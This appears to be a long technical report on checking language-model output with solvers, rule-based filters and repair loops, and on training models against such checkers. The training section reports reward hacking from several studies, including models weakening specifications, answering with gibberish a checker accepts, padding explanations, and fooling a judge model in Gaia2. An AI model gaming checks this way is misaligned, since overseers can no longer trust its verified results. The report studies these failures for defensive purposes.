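One remedy is to run the filter before the formal check, so that the solver checks the text in its final form. PACE first rejects firewall rules that would, for example, block an essential service, and then tests the remaining rules against formal requirements, which also leaves the solver less work. For the airline, however, the filter could remove facts that the solver needs. If it wrongly masks the date of the request as personal data, the solver can no longer determine whether the request was on time. The filter also has to run first in every round, because a new draft may contain the card number again.

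Another remedy is to check again after every edit. The toolkit Guardrails AI has a setting that corrects the text by a fixed rule, validates the corrected text again, and prompts the model for a new version if validation fails. Repeating a formal check is slow, though, and each additional check can wrongly reject acceptable text.

An operator can avoid some of this work by restricting the filter to parts of the text that no formula covers. The filter can still remove a card number, because the airline's policy doesn't refer to card numbers. With this restriction, the pipeline has to record which words each formula came from, and the filter can no longer add notices about refunds. The restriction would also allow the filter to add "This is an automated estimate and may be wrong", which corresponds to no formula but changes how a passenger reads the decision.

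Some corrections satisfy a rule but ruin the text. In an example from Guardrails AI's *validator on fail actions*, the software turns "damn you!" into "you!", which has no banned words but means nothing. Asking the model to rewrite the sentence would usually work better, but it takes another round.

Finally, the airline can verify the filter's standard sentences in advance. It tests each one against the policy, without any passenger's facts, and keeps only those that are "valid". The 60-day notice fails this test. A 90-day notice would pass, because rule 3 rejects every request after 90 days. Testing in advance adds no delay for passengers, but someone has to repeat the test whenever the policy or a notice changes. If a notice has a blank for a name or a date, the test has to cover every value that could go in it.

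Verified sentences can also be safely added to a verified draft. If the policy alone implies the notice, and the policy and the passenger's facts imply the decision, then the policy and facts together imply both. In prose, though, a sentence can still change its meaning next to another one. The combination is also not guaranteed to be safe if the pipeline only checks that each part is free of contradictions. "A refund is due" and "No refund is due" can each be consistent with the policy when some facts are missing, but they can't both be true.

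The same difficulty affects PACE. Samdaliri and Yao prove that two verified sets of firewall rules remain safe when joined, without another full check, provided that conflicts are transitive, meaning that if rule A conflicts with B, and B with C, then A conflicts with C. Ordinary conflicts aren't transitive. A rule that allows some traffic conflicts with one that blocks it, and the blocking rule conflicts with the allowing one, so transitivity would require the allowing rule to conflict with itself. Two sets that are each consistent can therefore conflict once joined, and checking them again is safer.

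Wang and colleagues found a related problem in practice. In 542 first proofs, the solver confirmed every claim the model had left unproved, but 32 of these proofs still contained a faulty connection between steps.

Verifying the notices in advance gives the airline the most benefit for the effort, since it has few of them and they rarely change. If the filter also rewrites sentences freely, the finished message needs another check.

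### When the stages undo each other

Suppose the airline adds a second formal check that tests notices as general statements, but nobody corrects the 60-day notice. The pipeline then goes in a circle:

| Step | Stage | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Formal check | Passes the corrected draft |
| 2 | Filter | Adds the 60-day notice |
| 3 | Formal check | Rejects the notice |
| 4 | Model | Writes a draft without the notice |
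| 5 | Formal check | Passes the new draft |
| 6 | Filter | Adds the 60-day notice again |

More attempts can't help, because the filter requires a sentence that the formal check forbids. Only replies that avoid the subject of refunds could pass both checks, and those would be useless to the passenger.

The software can stop when a draft repeats an earlier one, but this can miss a loop because the model may word each draft slightly differently. Comparing the reasons for failure is more reliable. If the same missing notice and the same policy rule keep alternating, the two stages conflict, and a person has to decide which deadline is right. A limit on attempts also ends the loop, but it doesn't show the airline what went wrong.

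If an operator can express the filter's requirements as formulas, a solver can look for such conflicts before the system goes into use. If the conflict went unnoticed, every message about a refund would end up with staff.

Stages can also conflict because they run at the same time. NVIDIA's *Parallel Execution of Input and Output Rails* warns that input rails that change text can give wrong results when run in parallel, because the outcome depends on which finishes first. It recommends running them one after another.

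### HAIMEDA

HAIMEDA, the system for writing damage reports on medical devices, is the nearest documented case of a working pipeline that combines logic, fixed rules and feedback. Sigloch and Benzmüller developed it with a German expert witness whose assessments are legally binding. The expert has to keep case files confidential and can't send them to an outside service, so everything runs on one desktop computer. Sigloch and Benzmüller fine-tuned the model, a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, on 899 past reports.

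One of the logical rules that HAIMEDA applies before the model writes anything concerns safety-critical terms:

¬critical term ∨ (failure type ∧ risk category)

If the expert's notes contain such a term, the form must also state how the device failed and which risk category it belongs to. Otherwise the rule doesn't apply. Missing required information stops the request, while smaller gaps only trigger a warning.

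After the model writes a chapter, the system compares it with the source in both directions to find invented and missing details. It uses patterns to find dates, numbers and identifiers, then compares them exactly. It can recognize "2024-11-03" and "03.11.2024" as the same date, but an identifier has to match in full. For free text, it combines five measures of similarity, some based on shared words and others on meaning. By default, two statements match if their combined score is above 45% and the measures agree with a confidence above 40%. The system shows any discrepancy to the expert as a possible correction.

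Sigloch and Benzmüller tested each component with 100 runs. They used correct statements from real reports, versions with invented details, and versions with important information removed. These are the detection rates:

| What the system checked | Method | Invented content found | Missing content found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required input | Logic | not applicable | 100% |
| Dates, numbers and identifiers | Patterns and exact comparison | 83% | 90% |
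| Key phrases | Rules about meaning | 76% | 90% |
| Free-text statements | Similarity scores | 72% | 65% |

The 100% applies only to the form that the expert fills in. HAIMEDA's formal part makes sure that the model has enough input information, but it proves nothing about what the model then writes. In the 2024 proposal, by contrast, the proof concerns the output.

Exact comparison found only 83% of invented details, probably because the patterns didn't match some of them in the text. The results also omit how often the system flagged correct statements, which matters a lot to someone who has to review every warning.

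To measure the time saved, one expert wrote three reports with HAIMEDA and three without it. The cases were different but of similar scope, and the timing left out work that the system doesn't affect, such as inspecting devices. Writing time fell by 50% and research time by 33%, but the final review took twice as long. Overall, the timed work took 30% less time with HAIMEDA.

Six reports by one person are too few for a precise estimate, and the expert had helped design the system. More importantly, the saving comes from the writing and research tools, so it isn't evidence that the checks save time. Going through the system's warnings may be partly why the review took longer. The study also didn't measure whether the finished reports contained fewer errors than reports written without the system.

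HAIMEDA handles the order problem well because the expert reviews and signs the finished text. If a late correction contradicted something that had passed an earlier check, the expert could notice. This suits legal reports, which take a long time anyway, but an airline can't have someone read every chat message.

### How much each stage contributes

An ablation measures how much a stage contributes by removing it and comparing results on the same test. Sigloch and Benzmüller did not run one for HAIMEDA, and no published study appears to remove the formal check and the rule-based filter in turn from a pipeline that checks prose. The available ablations cover only parts of the design.

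*Structured Decomposition for LLM Reasoning* (2026) tests the logical step separately. A language model extracted facts from each case, and then either logical rules or the model itself decided which category the case belonged to. Letting the model decide lowered the F1 score by 9.7 points on average, to 70.1%, which was worse than ordinary prompting with a few examples (75.2%). But on the legal question of whether evidence is hearsay, the rules made almost no difference (75.9% against 75.2%), probably because the hard part was extracting the facts.

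*CARE* (2026), like AgentTrust, checks an AI agent's commands before they run and uses no formal proof. Removing the layer that analyzes what a command means cut its F1 score from 85.0% to 58.3%, while removing the pattern rules lowered it by 9.5 points. Adding a language-model judge for doubtful commands raised the score by less than a point but cut false alarms from 1.8% to 0.9%. In AgentTrust, the judge increased false alarms because it could only make verdicts stricter. The effect of a stage therefore depends partly on which verdicts the pipeline allows it to overrule.

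*Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety* (2025) added guards one at a time to a system that researches questions and writes reports. The guard on the user's request raised the rate of successful defense from 32.4% to 45.1%, and adding the later guards raised it to 53.7%. The first guard's larger gain doesn't prove that it is the most useful, because several guards may be able to catch the same case, and the catch is counted only for the one that runs first.

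In PACE, 977 of 1,000 firewall rules written by ChatGPT-5 passed the filter, and 963 of those also passed the formal check. The formal check stopped only 14 more rules, all because they depended on overly long chains of other rules. Its other four requirements stopped nothing. These figures come from first attempts, so they don't show whether the feedback loop helps. Firewall rules are also much easier to formalize than prose.

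Ablations can also mislead. *Deletion Is Not Substitution* (2026) examined 19 layered defenses against hidden instructions that hijack a model, 16 of which had been tested by removing or isolating individual stages. In the paper's own test, switching off one stage changed between 12 and 674 decisions, depending on how it was switched off.

The airline would also have to decide whether drafts go straight to the passenger or to staff when there is no formal check. The check would look much more useful if the alternative were sending drafts straight to passengers, because they would receive the wrong ones. The paper recommends also running a test that replaces the stage with one that always gives the same verdict.

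A fair test of a gray-box pipeline would run the same questions through four versions: no checks, the filter alone, the formal check alone, and both. It would also have to score the final messages users receive. If the researchers scored only the drafts the solver approved, they would miss the 60-day notice.

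## Can the same checks be used to train the model?

A repair loop corrects one draft but leaves the model unchanged, so the next passenger with the same question may get the same mistake. The airline can also use the checker's verdicts to adjust the model's weights so that fewer drafts fail. But the model may then learn the checker's mistakes along with its rules.

### From verdict to training signal

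One method is to rank two drafts by how many rules each follows. Suppose the airline's model answers the delayed passenger twice. Draft A is the original, which denies the refund and prints the card number. Draft B states the same facts, grants the refund and leaves out the card number.

| Rule | Draft A | Draft B |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A refund requires a cancellation or a delay over 3 hours | met | met |
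| 2. A refund requires that the passenger did not travel | met | met |
| 3. A refund requires a request within 90 days | met | met |
| 4. If all the conditions hold, a refund is due | broken | met |
| Filter: no full card number | broken | met |
| Total | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

Rules 1 to 3 only limit refunds, so a draft that denies one can't break them. Draft B wins, and the question, the preferred draft and the rejected draft together form one preference pair. A method called direct preference optimization (DPO) then adjusts the weights to increase this margin:

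margin = log(new P(B) ÷ old P(B)) − log(new P(A) ÷ old P(A))

P is the probability the model gives to a whole draft. If training doubles the probability of B and halves that of A, the margin is log 2 − log ½, or about 1.39.

Counting rules is crude because "Please contact our staff" breaks none of the five and so ties with draft B. The table also omits the filter's outdated rule about the 60-day notice. If the airline counted that rule too, the model would learn to write the notice itself, and might well keep doing so after someone corrected the filter.

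The other method, reinforcement learning, pays a reward for each draft. In a common version called GRPO, the model writes a group of drafts for the same question, and each draft's score depends on how it compares with the group:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

If one draft of four passes and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The passing draft gets an advantage of +1.73 and becomes more probable, while the others each get −0.58 and become less probable. If all four fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

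### Driving plans and traffic rules

Yang, Bhatt and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models Using Formal Methods Feedback*, used preference pairs to train Llama 2, a model with 7 billion parameters, to write driving plans. They presented the work at the MLSys conference in 2024. Their procedure had five steps:

1. The model writes a plan in English for a task such as turning right at a traffic light.
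2. The model rewrites the plan using a fixed list of observations and actions, such as "car from left" and "stop".
3. A program turns the plan into an automaton, with one state for each step and conditions for moving between states.
4. A model checker, which explores every possible sequence of states, combines this automaton with another one that describes the traffic. It tests the combination against 15 rules in linear temporal logic.
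5. The plan that meets more rules becomes the preferred one in a pair.

After training on about 3,000 pairs, the plans met more than 90% of the rules, up from 60%. The share also rose on tasks that were not in the training data.

The model checker caught a mistake that a person could easily miss. The original plan for a right turn was to look for a car from the left, then look for pedestrians, then turn. But a car could arrive while the vehicle was checking for pedestrians. The trained model's plan checks for both in one step.

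The left-turn example in the supplement to *Fine-Tuning Language Models Using Formal Methods Feedback* is less reassuring. The original plan waited for a green left-turn light, then for oncoming traffic to clear. It broke a rule against turning without a green light, presumably because the light could change during the wait. The new plan turns as soon as the light is green. It meets all 15 rules but no longer includes the check for oncoming traffic that most passengers would probably want, because no rule requires one when the left-turn light is green.

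The improvement to 90% was also measured on the same rules that the researchers used for training. When they ran plans in a driving simulator, the plans met each of the five reported rules more often after training, but these rules came from the same set. The model checker's guarantee holds only if the traffic automaton includes every change that can happen on the road.

### Proofs as rewards

Training models with rewards from automatic checkers has since become standard in math and coding. These checkers usually compare a model's answer with a known one or run its program on a few tests. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a program verifier, which tries to prove that a program meets its specification for every input.

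A plain pass-or-fail reward would often have given no signal, because nearly all early attempts failed. The verifier breaks each proof into smaller obligations, so Ma and colleagues gave partial credit for the weighted share of these that the model had proved. They also ran an audit that could overrule the verifier, since a model can pass by weakening the specification or by assuming what it was supposed to prove. The scores were:

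| What the model submits | Score |
|---|---|
| A complete proof of the original specification | 2 to 3 |
| An honest partial proof | 0 to 1 |
| A proof that works only because the model changed the specification | −1 to 0 |
| Nothing | −1.5 |
| A "proof" that assumes its conclusion | −2 or lower |

The share of programs that passed rose from 66.1% to 93.5% on held-out problems from DafnyBench, a collection of small verified programs. Training with a pass-or-fail reward reached only 71.0%. However, the researchers had a precise specification for every problem, and an airline or a hospital would first have to write its own.

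### Law as a reward

Heydari and Leowald (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, propose a similar reward for law. A language model would translate a statute into a formal program, and a small piece of software called the kernel would check it. The reward has three tiers:

- **Full marks:** the program type-checks and passes its test suite. Type-checking means confirming that every operation applies to the right kind of thing, so that the program never adds a date to a sum of money, for instance.
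- **Partial credit:** the program type-checks, but the kernel finds that it violates a stated condition, such as "the tax owed is never negative".
- **Zero:** the program doesn't type-check.

Training would use GRPO to improve the translator, which is the weak step in a formal check, rather than the model that answers questions. It would start from statutes that experts have already formalized. The system would resample a group of translations if all of them failed, until the results varied, and discard the group if all of them passed. Legal experts would correct the hardest failures, and their corrections would become new training data.

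So far this is a design. Heydari and Leowald describe their paper as a theoretical foundation and report no trained system or benchmark. The programming language the design extends and the solver it relies on both exist, and other researchers have used GPT-4.1 to translate French tax law into that language, with valid syntax 88.8% of the time.

They also argue that the reward is "non-gameable in the relevant sense", because a sound checker never rewards an output it can't certify. This holds for the proof, but a model can still earn the reward with a wrong translation. For instance, a translation of the airline's policy with misplaced brackets would type-check and pass any test suite that doesn't include a cancelled flight with a late request, so it would earn the same full marks as the right translation. Heydari and Leowald acknowledge that a program may encode the wrong rule, but they don't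 treat this as a way to game the reward.

Experiments with program verifiers suggest that checks used for training need safeguards against exploitation by the model. In *Re:Form* (2025), a model wrote specifications for existing programs and earned a reward when a verifier confirmed them. It learned to write specifications so weak that they were trivially true. *SpecRL* (2026) therefore gives zero reward for empty specifications such as "ensures true", and *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) does the same for code that passes only by weakening its contract or switching the verifier off. The law proposal would need similar safeguards. It includes some, such as translating each program back into ordinary language and comparing the result with the statute, but that comparison isn't a proof.

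### Safety labels from checked rules

Lyu and Rahmani trained a model on labels from their eight rules about recorded attributes. The rules assign one of five verdicts, which from best to worst are helpful compliance, justified refusal, partial compliance, unjustified refusal and harmful compliance. For example, if a prompt has a sensitive topic and asks for a method, a refusal is justified and a useful answer counts as harmful compliance. Two responses to the same prompt form a preference pair when they get different verdicts.

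Before any labeling, a solver confirmed that no two rules with different verdicts can apply to the same case. Checking all 5,120 possible attribute combinations also revealed 476 that no rule covers, and the labeler gives no verdict on those. Anyone can recompute a label from the stored attributes without running the language model again.

Lyu and Rahmani trained Gemma-4-12B with DPO and measured how often it refused harmless prompts that merely resemble unsafe ones, and how often it refused toxic prompts. They also trained it on labels from a language-model judge, using the same 443 pairs:

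| Training labels | Harmless prompts refused | Toxic prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 45.2% | 86.1% |
| Written rules | 40.5% | 85.0% |
| Language-model judge | 45.6% | 84.8% |

The rules reduced needless refusals by about five points more than the judge did, with no detectable difference on toxic prompts. This is encouraging, but the rule-based labeler selected the pairs, which may favor it. A simple pattern search counted the refusals, so the figures don't show whether the answers were safe or useful.

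The solver checks the rules but not the attributes that a language model supplies to them. The labeler agreed with the majority of six people on whether a prompt asked for step-by-step instructions in only 76% of the cases it could process. In all 43 errors, it found a request for steps where the majority saw none. On a sensitive topic, that error can cause a helpful answer to be labeled "harmful compliance" and so teach the model to refuse. When a different language model assigned the prompt attributes, 40 of the 465 labels in the main dataset were reversed and another 29 disappeared.

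### When the model learns the checker's mistakes

During training, a model writes many drafts. If one kind of wrong draft passes the checks often enough, the model learns to write more like it. Researchers call this reward hacking.

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested rule-based checkers on math problems with known answers. The checkers were over 99% precise, meaning that nearly every answer they passed was correct. But they rejected 14% of correct answers on average, for reasons such as "3 hours" not matching "180 minutes". Having a small language model recheck the rejected answers raised the trained model's average score from 55.0% to 57.3%.

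The researchers then trained the small model to be a better checker. On a fixed set of answers, its precision rose from 68% to 73% and its recall from 49% to 62%. But it was a worse source of rewards. After about 450 training steps, the rewards it gave jumped, while the quality of the answers, as judged by GPT-4o, fell. The model being trained on those rewards had learned to reply with a single "{" or long stretches of gibberish, which the checker accepted. A different checker, which gives its verdict without first writing out its reasoning, stayed close to GPT-4o's verdicts throughout.

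Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies in *Checking the Checkers* and concluded that the kind of error a checker makes matters more than how often it makes errors. Random errors mostly slow learning, but a false acceptance that the model can learn to trigger may ruin it. In an arithmetic experiment by Egashira and colleagues, a model trained with a checker that wrongly rewarded answers containing the word "python" ended with 0.6% accuracy, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker.

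For random errors, Gupta and Joshi give a factor by which the learning signal shrinks:

J = 1 − false acceptance rate − false rejection rate

Amazon's ARc, at its default setting, passed 1.8% of wrong answers and failed to pass 85.1% of correct ones. That gives J = 1 − 0.018 − 0.851 = 0.13, so a model trained against it would get about an eighth of the full signal. But ARc's errors are probably not random. Its three translations are more likely to agree when an answer is simply worded, so a model might learn to write more clearly. It might also learn to leave out any detail that is hard to translate, which would raise the pass rate and make the answers less useful.

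*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) calculates the true quality of an answer, which most of these studies have to estimate. Small models explained the decisions of access-control policies with 124,416 possible cases, few enough for a program to work out exactly which facts decide each one. One flawed checker tested only whether the facts in an explanation were enough to settle the decision. A model trained on this checker's score learned to cite nearly everything, in one case eight facts where three would do. The checker's score reached 0.94 while the true score fell from 0.73 to 0.67. Training on the true score instead raised it to 0.87.

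An airline assistant could do the same by reciting the whole refund policy in every reply. Each sentence would be correct, but the passenger wouldn't learn which condition decided the case.

The size of the damage is uncertain. Training with the flawed checker was 0.22 points worse than exact training in the first setup, but only 0.02 to 0.10 points worse when the researchers used other software and models. They could still predict the type of failure by testing the checker alone. They gave it pairs of explanations whose true scores they knew and counted how often it ranked the worse one higher. The flawed checker did so 21% of the time. A checker that evaluated only the final decision did no better than chance.

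*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) also recommends attacking a checker before training against it. For the airline, this would mean running wrong, padded, evasive and nonsensical drafts through the whole pipeline, including the translation. The pipeline's language-model parts need the most attention. In *Gaia2* (2026), an agent fooled the language-model judge inside a larger checker by filling its answers with increasingly complex code, and adding a style check stopped this.

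### Is the checker still independent at release?

Training the model with these checks does not affect the validity of a solver's proof, which depends only on the formulas. But it can change how often the whole check catches a wrong answer.

Suppose the airline's model writes 1,000 drafts, of which 100 are wrong, and the check stops 90 of those. Training then removes nine tenths of the errors that the check can detect and none of the others:

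| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts | 100 | 19 |
| Stopped by the check | 90 | 9 |
| Sent to passengers | 10 | 10 |
| Share of wrong drafts caught | 90% | 47% |

Passengers would receive just as many wrong answers as before, or more if the model had also learned to exploit the check. But the airline would see the check stop only a tenth as many drafts, and might wrongly conclude that its assistant had become ten times as reliable.

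Training may also reduce errors that the check can't detect, because a model that learns the refund policy properly should improve in general. To find out, the airline needs evidence that wasn't used in training. Ma and colleagues used the tests that software projects had written for their own code. When the model also had to fix the real software, the share of problems it solved according to those tests rose from 59.6% to 72.5%. This is better evidence of improvement than a higher pass rate from the verifier used for the reward.

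A second language model is a weaker safeguard, because different models tend to make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading judges together provide only about as much information as two independent ones. A separate judge can still expose problems. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared a strong checker used in training with a panel of other models. On medical questions, the panel rejected 15% to 21% of the criteria that the checker had newly credited.

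The airline can therefore use the same solver in training and at release, but it should measure the pipeline's error rate again on the trained model's drafts. Staff should judge a random sample of the drafts that passed, because counting rejected drafts doesn't measure false acceptances. The airline could also keep some test cases, or a separately written translator, out of training.

Training helps most when a pipeline rejects too many drafts. If more first drafts are right, passengers wait through fewer rounds of repair and staff handle fewer cases. But a trained model still generates its words by probability, so training can't guarantee that any single reply is right. Even at a 93.5% pass rate, about one program in fifteen fails, and the only way to find out which ones is to run the verifier on every program.

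## Can ethics and law be written as rules a machine can check?

So far, the pipeline has mostly checked drafts against the airline's own policy, but Pantha and colleagues also promised output that is ethical and complies with the law. A machine can check a draft against a legal or moral norm once someone has turned the norm into conditions with definite answers. This barely changes the meaning of some norms, but for others the conditions express one person's view of what the norm requires, and the machine can only check drafts against that view.

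### Rules and standards

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. A rule specifies the required conduct in advance, as in "tell users that they are talking to an AI". A standard, such as "act with reasonable care", requires someone to judge afterwards whether the conduct was good enough.

A filter can handle the disclosure rule almost perfectly. The airline writes one sentence, "You are talking to an AI system", and the filter adds it to the first message of every conversation. The passenger also has to understand the sentence, however, and some passengers don't read English. Adding a fixed sentence can't satisfy the requirement of reasonable care, which depends on what the airline knew, how likely a mistake was and what it would have cost to prevent one.

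Many laws mix conditions a program can check with conditions that require judgment. In Germany, a hospital may perform certain operations only if it expects to reach a minimum number of them a year, and insurers can reject its forecast if they have "justified substantial doubts". A program can compare a number with the minimum, but Bae (2026) points out in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* that it can't encode the judgment about doubts. Over four years of decisions, the share of hospital sites below the minimum that could still perform the operations rose from 34% to 64%, and no threshold rule can reproduce those decisions.

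### Open texture

Even a rule with concrete words has unsettled cases. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called this the "open texture" of language and illustrated it with a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (Caputo, 2024) uses Hart's example to explain why AI developers find it hard to specify principles such as fairness. The rule clearly bans cars. Bicycles and baby strollers fit some definitions of "vehicle", but banning strollers seems unreasonable. It's also unclear whether the rule bans an ambulance responding to a heart attack, or a military truck that the town wants to mount as a memorial.

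Hart argued that a word has a settled core of meaning and a "penumbra" of disputed cases around it. An official can simply apply the word to core cases but has to use discretion in the penumbra, guided by considerations such as the rule's purpose. If the council wanted to prevent high-speed accidents, the rule bans cars, might ban bicycles, and allows tricycles. Adding definitions helps only up to a point, because the definitions have disputed cases too.

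The airline's policy has the same problem. Suppose a flight takes off, turns back after an hour and lands where it started, and the airline puts everyone on another flight the next morning. It isn't obvious whether the airline "cancelled" the first flight, or whether its passengers "travelled". It would be safer to let the labeler answer "unclear" and send those cases to staff than to make it choose true or false.

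Courts settle such cases one at a time. Each decision becomes a precedent, and in Caputo's account of Hart, the precedents gradually clarify what a phrase means. The airline can do the same by recording how staff decided the case of the turned-back flight and adding it to its rules and tests.

Ethics is harder than law to write as rules a machine can check, because no court has authority to settle what "fair" or "harmful" means in ethics. A company can adopt a code of conduct and check drafts against it. But passing shows only that a draft fits the code, and people can reasonably think the code is wrong.

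### Encoding a provision with an exception

To encode a provision, someone has to define its terms, attach each exception to the rule that it limits, and decide which rule prevails if two conflict. Bae did this for the Korean law on small and medium enterprises (SMEs), which qualify for tax and financing benefits. Leaving out the tests of who owns the firm, the main rule during the years Bae studied was roughly:

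SME ⇔ small ∨ (grace ∧ ¬used)

- **small:** the firm's average revenue and its assets are within the legal limits.
- **grace:** the firm is in the three years after it outgrew those limits.
- **used:** the firm has already had a grace period.

The grace period is an exception to the size limits, and "¬used" is an exception to that exception. A firm that outgrows the limits for the first time stays an SME for three years. If it shrinks and then outgrows them again, it loses the status at once.

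In 2015 Korea changed the size limits. A transitional provision let firms that were SMEs under the old limits keep that status until March 31, 2018. It also stated that these firms "shall not be deemed SMEs" under the grace period. The provision doesn't make clear whether this bar was temporary or permanent:

- **Temporary bar:** SME ⇔ small ∨ protected now ∨ (grace ∧ ¬used ∧ ¬protected now)
- **Permanent bar:** SME ⇔ small ∨ protected now ∨ (grace ∧ ¬used ∧ ¬ever protected)

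A firm might be over the limits in 2019 after having this protection until 2018. It is still an SME if the bar was temporary, because its grace period began when the protection ended, but not if the bar was permanent. The formulas for both readings are consistent, so a solver cannot determine which is correct.

Bae found no court decision or official interpretation that settles whether the bar is permanent or temporary, and chose the permanent reading. The two readings give different answers for 189 annual reports in which companies stated their own status. The companies' statements fit the permanent reading in 130 of these reports and the temporary one in 59. A practicing lawyer also favored the permanent reading. Bae cautions that companies' habits show only how they applied the provision and don't establish what it means.

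### Why "must" needs its own symbol

Laws and policies also contain duties, and people sometimes break them. Suppose the airline's policy adds: "We must pay a refund within 7 days. If we pay late, we must add 10%." A naive encoding treats each duty as a fact:

- refund due ⇒ paid on time
- (refund due ∧ ¬paid on time) ⇒ 10% added

Now suppose the airline pays a refund after 12 days. The first formula rules this out, so the solver finds a contradiction before it considers the extra 10%, and the rule about late payment can never have any effect. If the software doesn't test for contradictions first, it will pass both "we added 10%" and "we did not add 10%", because everything follows from a contradiction.

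Deontic logic, the logic of duties and permissions, solves this with a symbol O for "it is obligatory that":

- refund due ⇒ O(paid on time)
- (refund due ∧ ¬paid on time) ⇒ O(10% added)

O(paid on time), the duty to pay on time, can be true when "paid on time" is false. That combination is a violation, not a contradiction, and it triggers the duty to add 10%. Permission needs no new symbol, because an act is permitted when there is no duty to avoid it. For simple policies, an ordinary solver can get the same result with two variables, "must pay on time" and "paid on time".

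Language models can make mistakes of this kind without anyone noticing. In *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a model from January 2024 turned several norms into code. Three of the programs ran and looked plausible but were wrong. One contained a check that was always true, so no conduct could fail it. Newer models will do better, but the way to catch such a check is still to run the program on cases with known answers.

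### How well do models formalize the law?

Models can capture the structure of a law fairly well, but they have more trouble with its meaning. *Legal Requirements Translation from Law* (2025) reports high correctness scores for GPT-4o when it converted 13 US state laws on data breaches into Python code.

Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, had nine models turn ten provisions of EU law, including parts of the AI Act and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), into trees of conditions joined by "and" and "or". One of the nine, Claude Opus 4.6, matched the conditions that meant the same thing in different trees, and a solver then listed every combination of facts on which two trees gave different answers. Roughly half of the 304 pairs of trees with enough in common to compare disagreed on at least one case. Pairs that shared more of their structure were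 slightly more likely to disagree, so a reviewer can't judge agreement by how similar two trees look.

One disagreement was about the AI Act's ban on certain systems that use biometric data, such as faces, to sort people by race. The ban has an exception that mentions law enforcement. Four models interpreted the exception as covering any use by the police, and four others as covering police use only if the data was also acquired lawfully. The European Commission and civil-society groups disagree about the same clause, so the ambiguity is real. Another disagreement, about unfair contract terms, came from one model's mistake. The solver can't distinguish ambiguities from mistakes, so Vernie and Grabmair turn the disputed cases into short stories for a legal expert to read.

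The experiment was somewhat harder than real legal work because the models were given only the text of each article, without guidelines or court decisions. It could also miss shared mistakes. Two models made the same mistake about contract terms, and comparing them with each other would never reveal it.

Bae's study measures how much such shared readings can inflate a score. Four models wrote programs to decide whether a Korean company was an SME in a given year. Bae graded the programs against a handwritten version of the law, and then against 10,901 statements that companies had made in their annual reports. These are the results for Gemini 3.8 Flash:

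| What the model received | Agreement with Bae's version | Agreement with the companies |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the provisions it needed | 98.9% | 89.0% |
| A fixed list of the main provisions | 96.8% | 88.4% |
| Only the current law | 94.5% | 86.3% |
| No legal text | 93.9% | 86.6% |

The 98.9% score mostly shows that the programs copied Bae's reading well, not that the problem is nearly solved. That reading agreed with the companies in only 89.1% of cases. The last row also shows that the model had already learned much of the law before anyone supplied it.

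Not all of the missing 11% is legal error. In a sample of 60 disagreements, about a third seemed to involve ownership tests that Bae left out, and about a quarter involved grace periods that began before the data. Some companies may also have misreported their status. Still, a developer who tests a program only against their own reading of the law would miss this gap.

*Neuro-Symbolic Compliance* (2026) describes a system for financial law. If the solver doesn't find the violation that the developers expect, the system rewrites the formulas until it does. The known outcome can then no longer be used to test the formulas, because they were rewritten to reproduce it.

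Two other results suggest where a solver helps. On rules for formatting legal citations, which involve very little moral judgment, *Bye-bye, Bluebook?* (2025) found that adding a program that applies the rules raised the accuracy of six models from 42.6% to 75.0%. In *Know Your Limits* (2026), models often decided that a conclusion followed from a legal text when the text left the matter open. A solver working on formulas left many more cases undecided, which is often the more useful answer for a refund decision.

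### MANTRA: two formal accounts of one policy

*MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that creates two formalizations to look for mistakes in them. The system builds tests for AI agents that have to follow a written manual, such as a company's rules for buying equipment. These agents act by calling tools, such as programs that look up stock or place an order. The tests examine the record of those calls, not the text the agent writes.

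MANTRA works as follows:

1. It splits the manual into passages, picks a few related ones, and has a language model invent a concrete task that involves them.
2. The model writes a set of checks for that task. They state which calls the record must contain, which it must not contain, and in what order certain calls must come.
3. Separately, the model writes a "world model" of the same passages. This lists what must be true before the agent may use each tool, and what changes afterwards.
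4. A solver looks for records of up to 16 calls that pass all the checks but break the world model. Such a record means that the checks are too weak or the world model is too strict.
5. A language model decides which of the two is at fault and proposes a repair, and the solver searches again. This can happen up to five times.
6. The solver then looks for records that the world model allows and that fail just one check. That check may be too strict, and a language model decides whether to remove it.
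7. If the two accounts still disagree, the case goes to a person.

In one example, an employee asks for a monitor that is in stock. The manual requires the agent to check the inventory before it assigns a warehouse worker to fetch the monitor. The first set of checks required both calls but did not specify their order. The solver produced a record in which the agent assigned the worker before checking the inventory. This record passed the checks but violated the world model, so the system added the missing ordering rule.

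MANTRA's "before" check for the order of two calls passes if the agent never makes the call in question, because nothing is then out of order. Its "precedes" check requires both calls to happen. If a rule is meant to require both calls but uses "before" by mistake, an agent that does nothing will pass.

Anand and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to generate 703 test cases from six manuals, the longest of which had 16,644 words and 148 tools. Automatic validation accepted 297 of them. The researchers read these and removed 12, mostly for technical faults such as requiring an exact phrase, which left 285. They discarded the unresolved cases instead of repairing them by hand, so about 59% of the generated cases did not reach the final set.

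That rejection rate is high, but Anand and colleagues observed that the disagreements that needed a person to resolve them came mainly from ambiguity in the manual. A company could therefore use this method to find the passages its lawyers should rewrite before software enforces them.

Agreement between the two accounts is weaker evidence because the same language model wrote both and could have misread the manual the same way twice. The researchers found no such case among those they inspected, which is encouraging, but they also designed the system. The solver also can't find conflicts that need more than 16 calls.

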